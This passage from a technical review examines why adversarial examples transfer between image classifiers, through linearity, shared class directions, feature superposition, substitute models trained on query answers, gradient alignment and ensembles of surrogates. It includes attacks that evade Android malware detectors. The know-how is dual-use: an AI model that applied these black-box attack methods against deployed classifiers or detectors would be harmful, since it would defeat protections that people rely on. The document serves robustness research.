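| Among all examples that fooled the maxout network | 54.6% | 16.0% |
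| Among those that also fooled the second model | 84.6% | 54.3% |

Dividing the first row by the second shows that about 65% of the examples also fooled softmax regression and about 29% fooled the RBF network. Softmax regression, a linear model, shared more of the errors and more often chose the same wrong digit, as the hypothesis predicts.

The RBF network is a problem for this reading, however. It agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of shared errors, far above the 11% expected by chance. It also matched softmax regression's answer 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear itself. But some digits look alike, and any model may mistake an altered 4 for a 9 more easily than for a 0. If so, part of the 84.6% agreement has nothing to do with linearity either. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that their hypothesis doesn't explain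 every shared mistake.

They also trained twelve maxout networks from different random seeds and combined their predictions. Perturbations designed against all twelve gave the combination an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations designed against only one member gave 87.9%. The choice of seed evidently made little difference, at least with perturbations this large, which could change each pixel by a quarter of its range.

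### The direction between class averages

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues studied an adversarial direction that anyone can compute from the data without training a model. For two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, let $\delta$ be half the difference between the average inputs, and move each input towards the other class:

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid y=+1] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid y=-1]\big), \qquad r = -\epsilon\, y\, \frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|}.$$

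A step as long as $\delta$ moves the average member of a class to the midpoint between the two classes. On average, it takes a step of about this length to change the prediction of an accurate linear classifier whose weights point partly along $\delta$.

To extend this to networks, they wrote the model as $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$, where $\phi$ stands for every layer except the last. Let $\delta_\phi$ be half the difference between the class averages of $\phi(x)$. Their theorem has two conditions. The cosine $\Delta$ of the angle between $w$ and $\delta_\phi$ must be much larger than the model's error rate, and the layers must roughly preserve the direction of the perturbation. For the latter condition, they split its effect into a part along $\delta_\phi$ and a sideways part of the same unit length:

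$$\phi(x+r) - \phi(x) = \alpha\,\delta_\phi + \beta\,\delta_\phi^{\perp}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[-y\alpha] \ge 1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}|\beta|.$$

On average, the perturbation must move the internal response at least halfway to the other class, with an allowance for sideways movement that might cancel the effect. If both conditions hold, the perturbation has a nonzero chance of fooling the model.

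That conclusion is weak, and its allowance is too small. The proof assumes that the cosine between $w$ and the sideways direction is at most $1-\Delta$, but it can be as large as $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$, because the squares of the cosines between $w$ and two perpendicular directions can add up to 1. For $\Delta = 0.51$, the correct multiplier of $\mathbb{E}|\beta|$ is 1.69 instead of 0.96. Linear models are unaffected because they have no sideways movement.

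The experiments don't depend on the proof. Tramèr and colleagues trained four kinds of model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and shifted each test image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 4.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on shifted images | $\Delta$ | Meets the published second condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
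| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The correct digit remained obvious, although some images showed a faint trace of the other digit. A single direction, computed from two averages, reduced the accuracy of three of the models to about chance or below. It was least effective against the convolutional network, the type of model most transfer studies use. The same idea also worked against Android malware detectors. Changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no properties of the apps cut accuracy from more than 94% to 65% for a linear detector and 72% for a neural network.

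Class averages are properties of the distribution and hardly change from one large sample to another, so this weakness should appear even in models with no training examples in common. Yet training on the same distribution, or even the same examples, doesn't guarantee transfer. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by adding an artificial clue to the 3s and 7s: two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel is informative alone, so a linear model can't use the clue, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values to predict the class perfectly.

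Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples of length 4 transferred between the linear and quadratic models. Afterwards, ordinary gradient perturbations still easily fooled the linear model, and reversing the sign of the pixels' product easily fooled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation worked on the other model. An attacker could still fool both by applying the two perturbations together.

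### Linear classifiers and simple networks

A perturbation that fools many models at once is easier to prove for classifiers that fit the same training set. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, used the support vector machine (SVM) with the largest margin, meaning the linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Its weights are a weighted sum of training examples:

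$$w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0.$$

Now take any other linear classifier, with weights $w$ and offset $b$, that gets every training example right by a margin of at least $\gamma$. Then

$$w \cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i > 0.$$

The two sets of weights must point partly the same way, so moving an input far enough against $w^*$ also changes the other classifier's answer. For the training example nearest the other classifier's boundary, a step just longer than the SVM's margin is always enough.

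Charles and colleagues then extended the result to two linear classifiers trained on independent samples of $n$ examples each. Suppose no input is longer than $R$, no weight vector is longer than $B$, and each classifier gives the right answer with a score of at least 1 on all but a fraction $\rho$ of its own sample. With probability at least $1 - 4/n^2$, a single direction is adversarial for both classifiers on a common set of examples. This set includes roughly $(1-2\rho)n$ examples from each sample, minus $2BR\sqrt{n}$ and another term that becomes negligible for large $n$.

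The result shows that training on separate samples from one distribution is enough for a shared direction to exist, but it does not limit how far an input must move along that direction to be misclassified. It also does not imply that an attack on one model will find the direction. The most natural attack on a linear classifier moves the input at right angles to the boundary, but Charles and colleagues illustrate two classifiers that fit the same points, where this attack computed on either one fails on the other.

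They proved a weaker result for neural networks. It covers two-layer networks with nonnegative second-layer weights and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. All the networks had to classify the same training set correctly, so the result doesn't cover independent samples. In such a network, the inputs classified as $-1$ form a convex region, meaning the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Take any training example $a$ labelled $-1$ and any $b$ labelled $+1$. If some input in the region could move forever in the direction $b - a$ without leaving, then so could $a$. But $a$ reaches $b$, which is outside the region, after one step. The direction $b - a$ is therefore adversarial for every such network at every input it classifies as $-1$.

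This direction also works on linear classifiers, but the SVM's direction need not work on the networks. Charles and colleagues found a similar imbalance on MNIST with 50 SVMs and 50 neural networks, each trained on 10,000 randomly chosen images. Examples built on networks often fooled other networks and did much better than random noise against SVMs. Examples built on SVMs fooled other SVMs but did only slightly better than noise against networks. If networks closely resembled the linear classifier for their training set, as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, the examples built on SVMs should have fooled networks more often.

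### A shared perturbation for almost any two accurate classifiers

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) makes strong assumptions about the data but none about the type of model. It assumes that a function $g$, called a generator, produces every image from a list $z$ of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers. The generator must be smooth, so that small changes to $z$ cause only small changes to the image. In the simplest case, moving $z$ by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$, for some constant $L$.

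Their third theorem concerns two classifiers, $f$ and $h$, that disagree on at most a fraction $\delta$ of images. This holds if each has an error rate of at most $\delta/2$. The theorem also requires that no class make up more than a fraction $\tfrac12 - \delta$ of $f$'s answers. Then the probability that a random image has a perturbation of length at most $\eta$ that changes both classifiers' answers is at least

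$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2} - 2\delta.$$

The bound comes from a property of the normal distribution. If a region contains at least half of the probability, nearly every point lies within a distance of 2 or 3 of it, however many dimensions there are. A typical $z$ has length about $\sqrt{d}$, so this distance is relatively small when $d$ is large.

Suppose both classifiers have an error rate of 2.5%, so $\delta = 0.05$. With $\eta = 2L$, the middle term is 0.17 and the bound is $1 - 0.17 - 0.10 = 0.73$. With $\eta = 3L$, the bound rises to about 0.89. The $2\delta$ term is the extra reduction in the bound from having to fool two classifiers instead of one, and a larger budget can't remove it. With error rates of 20% each, the guarantee could never exceed 20%.

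The theorem requires only that two classifiers be accurate on the same distribution, not that they share training examples. In this respect it fits the evidence that networks trained on separate halves of a dataset share weaknesses. But it proves only that a shared perturbation exists, which may be of little help to an attacker. With the altered 3s and 7s, a perturbation that fooled both models also existed, but neither model's own adversarial examples transferred.

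The assumptions are also hard to reconcile with human vision, because the bound holds for any classifier, including a person. Fawzi and colleagues point out that either small perturbations can fool people in the same way, or no smooth generator with many dimensions produces natural images. If people do resist such perturbations, the theorem can't explain transfer on natural images unless its assumptions are changed.

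### Separating the sample from the distribution

A small calculation shows how much shared examples and a shared distribution can each contribute. Suppose each input has 1,000 coordinates and belongs to one of two equally common classes, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. Each coordinate is normally distributed with variance 1, and the average input in class $y$ is $y\mu$, where $\mu$ has a squared length of 10. A linear model multiplies each of its $n$ training examples by its label and takes the average:

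$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i = \mu + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{predicted } y = \mathrm{sign}(w \cdot x).$$

The vector $\mu$ comes from the distribution and the noise from the particular sample. The noise has a squared length of about $1000/n$. Two models with separate samples have unrelated noise, which is almost perpendicular in so many dimensions, so the cosine $c$ between their weights is about

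$$c \approx \frac{10}{10 + 1000/n}.$$

This is 0.5 for $n = 100$ and 0.91 for $n = 1{,}000$. Because the models are linear, their gradient alignment has the same magnitude.

Now move each input by a length of 4 directly against the first model. A model whose weights have cosine $c$ with the first one's then has an error rate of about

$$\Phi\!\left(4c - \frac{10}{\sqrt{10 + 1000/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. For $n = 100$, the fraction equals 2.24. The attacked model has $c = 1$, which gives $\Phi(1.76)$, or 96% errors. A model trained on a separate sample has $c = 0.5$, which gives $\Phi(-0.24)$, or 41%.

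If the models share a fraction $s$ of their examples, they also share some noise, and the cosine becomes $(10 + 1000s/n)/(10 + 1000/n)$. If the second model's data instead come from a distribution whose class difference is perpendicular to $\mu$, the cosine is about zero and the attack has no effect.

| What the second model shares with the attacked one | Its error rate, $n = 100$ | Its error rate, $n = 1{,}000$ |
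|---|---|---|
| Neither the distribution nor the examples | 1% | 0.1% |
| The distribution only | 41% | 73% |
| The distribution and half the examples | 78% | 79% |
| The distribution and all the examples | 96% | 84% |

With 100 examples, sharing the distribution adds 40 percentage points and sharing the sample adds another 55. With 1,000, the distribution adds 73 points and the sample only 11. The strict transfer rate, which counts only inputs that fooled the first model, rises from 41% with 100 examples to 86% with 1,000 when the models have separate samples. In this model, shared examples matter most when there are few of them relative to the number of dimensions.

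The example also shows a gap in the 2014 explanation, since models can generalize well without having similar weights. Even with 100 examples, both models classify 98.7% of ordinary inputs correctly, but the cosine between their weights is only 0.5. Good generalization also doesn't ensure that the guarantee for independent samples is useful. For both sample sizes here, Charles and colleagues' formula gives a negative number of examples, so it guarantees nothing.

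An attacker who knew $\mu$ could do better against an unseen model. A step of length 4 along $\mu$ gives any model trained on 100 examples an error rate of about 72%, compared with 96% from attacking the model directly and 41% from attacking another model. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues similarly found that a perturbation made by averaging over nine networks fooled fresh copies more often than one built on a single network.

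However, the step of 4 covers much of the distance between the classes, even though it is only about an eighth of a typical input's length. Even the best possible classifier, which uses $\mu$ itself, would misclassify 37% of the altered inputs for $n = 100$ and 74% for $n = 1{,}000$. The percentages show how closely the models' directions agree, but they don't predict the effects of imperceptible changes to photographs.

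The calculation also leaves out the differences that random starts create between neural networks trained on the same sample. Two of these linear models trained on the same sample are identical, so every successful attack transfers. An explanation of why neural networks share weaknesses must include the conditions under which the data lead them to similar solutions.

### Features that overlap inside a network

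Two papers that first appeared in 2025 investigate superposition as a possible cause of these shared weaknesses. Superposition is a network's use of overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a concept, such as "frog", that the network represents as a direction in its internal activity. ResNet-18, for example, must distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 numbers in its last internal layer. At most 512 directions can be perpendicular to one another in that space, so some of the class directions must overlap.

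Overlap causes interference. Suppose feature $i$ has direction $v_i$, with length 1, and is active to degree $a_i$. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the sum of the errors stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly and make them add up. If 100 features each overlap with "frog" by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading for "frog". Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that adversarial examples might work this way.

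Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, developed this into an explanation of transfer:

1. Correlations in the data influence which features overlap. If two features often occur together, interference between them would cause frequent errors, so training moves their directions towards right angles. Features that rarely occur together can overlap at little cost.
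2. The overlap determines which perturbations work. Consider a linear network that turns an input $x$ into a shorter internal vector $h = W_e x$ and gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot h$. The best perturbation of a given $\ell_2$ length for raising class $k$ above class $j$ is proportional to $W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$.
3. Networks with the same overlap have the same best perturbations. If one network's internal directions are a rotated copy of another's, the rotation cancels in this formula.

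Three classes in two dimensions are enough to illustrate the mechanism. Suppose that each class has one input, and that the network uses the same direction to store a class and to read it. Classes 1 and 2 have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. In network A, class 3 has the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. In network B, it has $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. To change the answer from class 1 to class 2, the best perturbation changes the three inputs in the following proportions:

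$$\text{A: } (-1,\; 1,\; 0), \qquad \text{B: } (-1,\; 1,\; -\sqrt{2}).$$

In network B, lowering the evidence for class 3 helps class 2 outscore class 1, while in network A it makes no difference. The cosine between the two networks' perturbations is 0.71, so a perturbation built on either network has 71% of the largest possible effect on the other. The networks have the same number of dimensions and store the same classes, differing only in how those classes are arranged.

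Matching overlap is sufficient for shared attacks but not necessary. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that compute the same function from different internal representations. If the first network's output is $w \cdot \phi(x)$, the second can apply any invertible matrix $Q^{-1}$ to $\phi(x)$ and compensate with the weights $Q^\top w$. Every perturbation of the input then has the same effect on both outputs, even when $Q$ changes the angles between internal features. Differences in overlap therefore reduce transfer only if they change the function a network computes.

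Gupta and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding the perturbation to the internal representation instead of the input. If $Q$ is a random rotation, the best such perturbation for one network is as likely to help the other as to harm it, and with 512 dimensions its effect on the other is typically about 4% as large. They then trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Input perturbations worked about as well on new networks, or slightly worse, while perturbations of internal layers mostly failed. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, which would be enormous on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so the input perturbations may have worked partly because they degraded the images. The contrast still suggests that separately trained networks can share input weaknesses without using the same internal coordinates.

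### Tests on synthetic data

Stevinson and colleagues tested the explanation by inventing a task in which they could calculate the true class of any altered input. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, mostly zeros, divided into one block per class, and the correct class is the block with the largest sum. A linear network had to compress the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes and then choose a class, which it did with over 95% accuracy. A perturbation counted as adversarial only if it changed the network's answer but not the true class.

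Perturbations found by PGD closely matched those predicted from feature overlap. The average cosine between them was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30, compared with 0.00 for random directions. This is a weaker test than it looks, because the formula for the best perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows the gradient of a loss built from those scores. In a linear network, the two perturbations should nearly agree whether or not any features overlap.

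When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, which removed the overlap, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. More classes also give an attacker more wrong answers to aim for, but that can't fully explain the drop, since a network with five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy with ten classes.

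To study transfer, Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tended to be active together and trained ten networks from different random starts on each kind of data. For all 45 pairs of networks, they compared the angles between class directions and tested each network's adversarial examples on the other. The similarity column below shows the correlation between two networks' sets of angles, for 6 classes in 2 dimensions.

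| Data | Similarity of feature geometry | Transfer rate (mean and standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs active independently | 0.18 | 5% ± 5% |
| Inputs active in pairs | 0.47 | 33% ± 18% |
| Classes arranged in a circle, with neighbours often active together | 0.92 | 98% ± 11% |

The networks in each row learned the same task from the same distribution, but transfer ranged from almost none to almost complete across rows, so a shared distribution alone does not determine how much attacks transfer. When the inputs are independent, the classes are interchangeable and many arrangements work equally well, so the random initialization determines which one a network learns. When the inputs are correlated in a circular pattern, there is essentially one good arrangement, apart from rotations and reflections.

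This is the strongest evidence for the account, but the data differ between rows, so the correlations could affect transfer in some way other than through the angles. A more direct test would keep the data fixed and check whether pairs with more similar angles also have higher transfer rates.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) used a different synthetic task, in which a small network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. The rarer the features were, the more of them the network stored and the easier it was to attack. The main exception was a temporary gain in robustness when the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of stored features, and in one comparison the average interference was twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust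 one.

Changing the amount of superposition thus changed robustness, and training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. But the robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from the number of features they stored, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number. Gorton and Lewis did not test whether attacks transfer.

### Tests on image classifiers

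Because nobody has a complete list of the internal features of real classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues studied only the last layer, where each class has a known direction. They trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them, and put a narrow layer before the step that chooses a class. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of all the other classes. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

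On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. These correlations exclude the original and target classes, which would have inflated them.

Some of this pattern follows from the design. Each class score is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the narrow layer. With only two numbers, ten scores can't change independently, so an attack that raises one class above another must affect the rest in a fairly predictable way. The correlation also rose without a narrow layer, from 0.14 to 0.79, as stronger weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6. That makes the effect more relevant to ordinary training, but some of this rise also follows from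 the scores having fewer dimensions in which to vary.

Networks trained from different random seeds developed similar patterns of overlap. The correlation between their patterns was 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10, depending on the width of the narrow layer, and 0.89 to 0.92 on CIFAR-100. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to have similar directions. The explanation requires networks to share these patterns for attacks to transfer, but Stevinson and colleagues did not report transfer rates between these image networks, so the link from shared patterns to transfer remains untested outside the synthetic task.

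Another of their measurements counts against superposition in the last layer as the main source of weakness. On CIFAR-10, an attack with a budget of 2/255 reduced accuracy from 57.6% to 11.5% in the network with two dimensions, removing 80% of its correct answers. With ten dimensions, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 13.8%, a loss of 85%. Giving each class its own dimension therefore barely affected adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, although it had eliminated them in the synthetic task. The overlap responsible could lie in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't change.

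Gorton and Lewis studied those earlier layers in ResNet18s trained on ImageNet, some of them adversarially. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features chosen from a much larger set. For the same number of active features, the reconstructions were more accurate for robust networks. Gorton and Lewis argue that dense superposition makes activity harder to reconstruct, so robust networks must have less superposition. They could think of no other cause, but adversarial training might make a network ignore fine detail, leaving less to reconstruct without changing how much the remaining features overlap.

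They also counted active features in the ordinary network. In its last stage, an average of 126 features were active for clean images, 128 for images altered by FGSM and 351 for images altered by PGD. The increase under PGD is consistent with an attack that exploits interference between many features, though they didn't count features for random noise or other unusual images. The counts are weaker evidence that this interference helps attacks transfer, because FGSM hardly increased the count, yet in several earlier comparisons its examples transferred better than those from attacks that take repeated steps.

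### Where the two accounts make different predictions

The non-robust feature account attributes fragility to patterns in the data, so every network that relies on such a pattern shares the weakness. The superposition account allows the same pattern to be fragile in one network and robust in another, depending on what it overlaps with in each. This implies that widening a network while keeping the data fixed should make it more robust. Widening did make the synthetic networks more robust, but widening the last layer of the vision transformers did not.

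The accounts also differ on what an adversarial perturbation should contain. If it works by reversing predictive patterns, an attack towards "car" should mostly add faint evidence of cars and remove evidence of the original class. If it exploits interference, it should also alter evidence for unrelated classes, in proportions that depend on the network. The truck misclassified as a car fits the interference account, at least in networks with a narrow layer.

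The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network learned real classes from adversarial perturbations alone, doesn't settle which account is right. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. In the linear network above, the best attack towards a class usually raises the true evidence for that class along with everything else that increases its score, so a new network could learn something from the attack under either account.

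Transfer is a better test. If using the same fragile patterns were enough to make adversarial examples transfer, networks that use the same evidence should share most of them. In the synthetic task with independent inputs, all the networks had to use the same evidence to reach their high accuracy, but only 5% of adversarial examples transferred. The superposition account predicts this result, but the non-robust feature account doesn't explain it without a further assumption about how networks combine what they learn.

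In real systems, the predictions may differ most for pretrained networks. When Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly 100%. The class directions were about equally spaced, and their order changed with each random start, so the networks no longer arranged the classes similarly. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 develop similar geometry because they confuse the same pairs of classes, and that the pretrained networks made too few mistakes for this to happen.

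Attacks should transfer poorly between these fine-tuned networks if overlap in the last layer controls transfer, and well if fragile patterns learned in pretraining control it. Other studies have found that attacks transfer well between models that share a pretrained backbone, but those studies didn't measure the arrangement of class directions, and the shared backbone could have its own overlap in earlier layers. Measuring transfer between the fine-tuned transformers would at least show whether the last layer matters.

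## How transfer attacks use the shared weakness

A transfer attack works only if the surrogate's loss rises in some of the same input directions as the target's, though the two models can differ in architecture, weights and internal representation. Training the surrogate on the target's training examples, or on others from the same distribution, often produces this overlap. An attacker who has neither can query the target and train the surrogate on its answers.

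### Learning from the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tested this on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers for users without revealing the architecture or weights. They had the service train a classifier on 50,000 MNIST digits, then acted as an attacker who could send it images and see only the digit it assigned to each.

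The attackers had the target label 100 images and trained their own network, called a substitute, on those labels. They then repeated the process with altered copies of the images, which brought the total to about 6,400 labelled images. They did this with two different starting sets.

| Starting images | What they share with the target's training images | Substitute's accuracy | Target's error rate on the substitute's adversarial examples |
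|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST test images | Distribution and task | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad | Task only | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The substitute that started from trackpad drawings was much less accurate but almost as useful to the attacker. The perturbation budget was 0.3 of the pixel range, so some of the errors may come from damage to the digits. The target also misclassified about 5% of ordinary digits. Both effects raise the two error rates alike and could hide a larger difference between the substitutes.

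An attacker can use the target's answers in place of its training data because the data affect an attack only through the function the target learned from them. Each answer shows which side of the target's decision boundary an image is on, so many answers near the boundary show roughly where it runs. They can also reveal quirks that came from the target's random initialization, which the training set alone wouldn't show. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues extended the method to other kinds of classifier and described it as knowledge transfer, in which one model learns what another has already learned. Because the substitute learns from the target, its success is weak evidence of how often independently trained models fail together.

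Papernot, Jha and colleagues compared the signs of the two models' gradients at each pixel to see why the attack worked. The signs agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the digits are, and agreement increased as the substitute learned from more answers.

They also concluded that a substitute's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well its adversarial examples transfer, since examples from the least accurate of three traffic-sign substitutes transferred about as well as those from the others, or better. But in their MNIST results, accuracy and transfer rate have a correlation of 0.88 across nine substitutes with different architectures. The three without convolutional layers had the lowest accuracy and the lowest transfer rates, so architecture may explain much of that correlation.

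### Budget, gradient size and alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much a transferred perturbation raises the target's loss. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss at an input $x$ with label $y$. If the perturbation $\delta$ is small, the target's loss changes almost linearly:

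$$L(f_T(x+\delta), y) \approx L(f_T(x), y) + \delta \cdot g_T.$$

The attacker can't compute $g_T$. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the best they can do is follow the surrogate's gradient for the full distance:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g_S}{\|g_S\|}.$$

Putting this perturbation into the approximation gives the rise in the target's loss:

$$\Delta L_T \approx \epsilon\,\frac{g_S \cdot g_T}{\|g_S\|} = \epsilon \cdot \underbrace{\|g_T\|}_{S} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{g_S \cdot g_T}{\|g_S\|\,\|g_T\|}}_{R}.$$

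$S$ is the size of the target's input gradient and $R$ is the gradient alignment. A white-box attack has $R = 1$ and raises the loss by $\epsilon S$, so a transferred attack achieves a fraction $R$ of that increase. Only the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters, because its size cancels out. If $R$ is negative, the perturbation lowers the target's loss and makes an error less likely.

For a model with two classes, Demontis and colleagues used the negative of the correct class's score as the loss, so the model misclassifies an image when the loss is above zero. Suppose the target's loss on an image is −1, its gradient has size 4 and the budget is 0.5. A white-box attack raises the loss by 2, to 1, and succeeds. With an alignment of 0.3, a transferred attack raises it by only 0.6, to −0.4, and fails. With an alignment of 0.6, the transferred attack raises it by 1.2, to 0.2, and succeeds.

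The alignment needed here is 1/(0.5 × 4) = 0.5, and doubling the budget would halve it to 0.25. This lower requirement may explain why larger budgets can raise transfer rates even when attacks already succeed on the surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues used the same condition to count adversarial directions on the surrogate, but here it applies to the target's gradient.

The formula fails when the target's loss curves sharply. Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained a target on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.15, then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. A one-step attack on the target itself succeeded in 10.12% of cases, while examples built on a substitute succeeded in 38.54%. This contradicts the formula, in which $R$ can't exceed 1. Farther from the input, the substitute's gradient was evidently a better guide to the target's weaknesses than the target's own gradient.

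### How much the surrogate depends on its training sample

Demontis and colleagues defined a third quantity that isn't in the formula, the variability of the surrogate's loss:

$$V(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[L(f_S(x), y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[L(f_S(x), y)\big]^2.$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_D$ is over surrogates trained on different samples $D$ from the same distribution. A multi-step attack searches for a point where the surrogate's loss is high. If such points move whenever the surrogate is retrained on a new sample, they depend on the particular examples in that sample, and a target trained on other examples may not share them.

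Demontis and colleagues tested all three quantities on models that told handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each surrogate and target on separate sets of 5,900 images, so the training sets came from the same distribution but shared no images. The models included linear classifiers, SVMs with curved boundaries, small neural networks and random forests. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularized version of each (regularization restricts training to keep a model simple). A similar experiment with Android malware detectors supported the main findings.

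| Quantity | What it describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size, $S$ | The target | Strongly regularized versions had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better |
| Gradient alignment, $R$ | The pair | Better-aligned pairs had more similar perturbations, and transferred attacks came closer to white-box success |
| Variability, $V$ | The surrogate | Strongly regularized versions had less variable loss and, on average, were better surrogates |

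Strongly regularized surrogates worked about as well when Demontis and colleagues gave them only a fifth of the surrogate training data. But gradient size and variability are comparable only between models trained by the same method. A weakly regularized logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to fool.

Demontis and colleagues did not rank the three quantities as predictors. Alignment ($R$) has the strongest case, because it is the only one that can be used to match surrogates to targets, and its correlation with the ratio of transferred to white-box error was statistically significant. But that ratio is not a transfer rate, and even a perfectly aligned surrogate achieves little against a target with very small gradients. Predicting the error rate therefore requires both $R$ and the size of the target's gradients ($S$). An attacker can't measure either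 on a hidden target, but can estimate the third quantity, $V$, by retraining the surrogate.

Random forests have no useful gradients, yet altered digits easily fooled them. One tree tested whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack changed the tree's answer by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Such thresholds may also explain why Katzir and Elovici's MNIST examples fooled random forests far more often than retrained networks. Random forests were much more robust in the malware experiment, where the attack changed only a few features of each app.

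### Why several surrogates work better than one

Averaging over several surrogates can improve alignment with a target that the attacker can't see. Suppose every model's gradient has length 1 and is the sum of a part common to all the models and a private part. Suppose also that the private parts are perpendicular to one another and to the common part. If the common part makes up a fraction $q$ of the squared length, any two models have an alignment of $q$. Averaging $T$ surrogates leaves the common part intact but shrinks the squared length of the private part from $1-q$ to $(1-q)/T$. The alignment between the average and an unseen target is then

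$$R_T = \frac{q}{\sqrt{q + (1-q)/T}}.$$

| Number of surrogates | Alignment with an unseen target, $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.30 |
| No limit | 0.32 |

Adding surrogates cannot raise the alignment above $\sqrt{q}$, because the target has a private part too. Still, tripling the alignment would triple the rise in the target's loss for the same budget. This fits He and colleagues' results with averaged networks on CIFAR-10.

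The February 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues covers more than 100 transfer attacks, all with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and allows a comparison on larger models. The table shows results for one basic attack on four vision transformers, using either ResNet-50 alone or four convolutional networks as surrogates.

| Target | One surrogate, any wrong answer | Four surrogates, any wrong answer | Four surrogates, chosen wrong answer |
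|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 14.5% | 32.2% | 0.0% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 52.6% | 0.6% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 67.5% | 0.9% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 65.3% | 0.9% |

Using four surrogates more than doubled untargeted success on every target, even though none of the surrogates was a transformer. The untargeted rates may include images that a target would have misclassified without the attack, but that would affect both columns equally.

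Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 surrogates for targeted attacks on seven other image classifiers, with a budget of 8/255. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time they doubled the number of surrogates:

$$\text{success rate} \approx \alpha \log T + C.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $C$ depended on the models and the chosen class. The pattern can't continue past a 100% success rate. Results also varied a lot depending on which surrogates Liu and colleagues picked when they used only a few. As they added more, the perturbations began to look like the chosen object, which suggests that the attack relied more on features that many models recognize.

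However, plain averaging stopped making progress with many surrogates, because their gradients increasingly cancelled one another until the average was close to zero. Methods that favour directions on which the surrogates agree avoided this problem.

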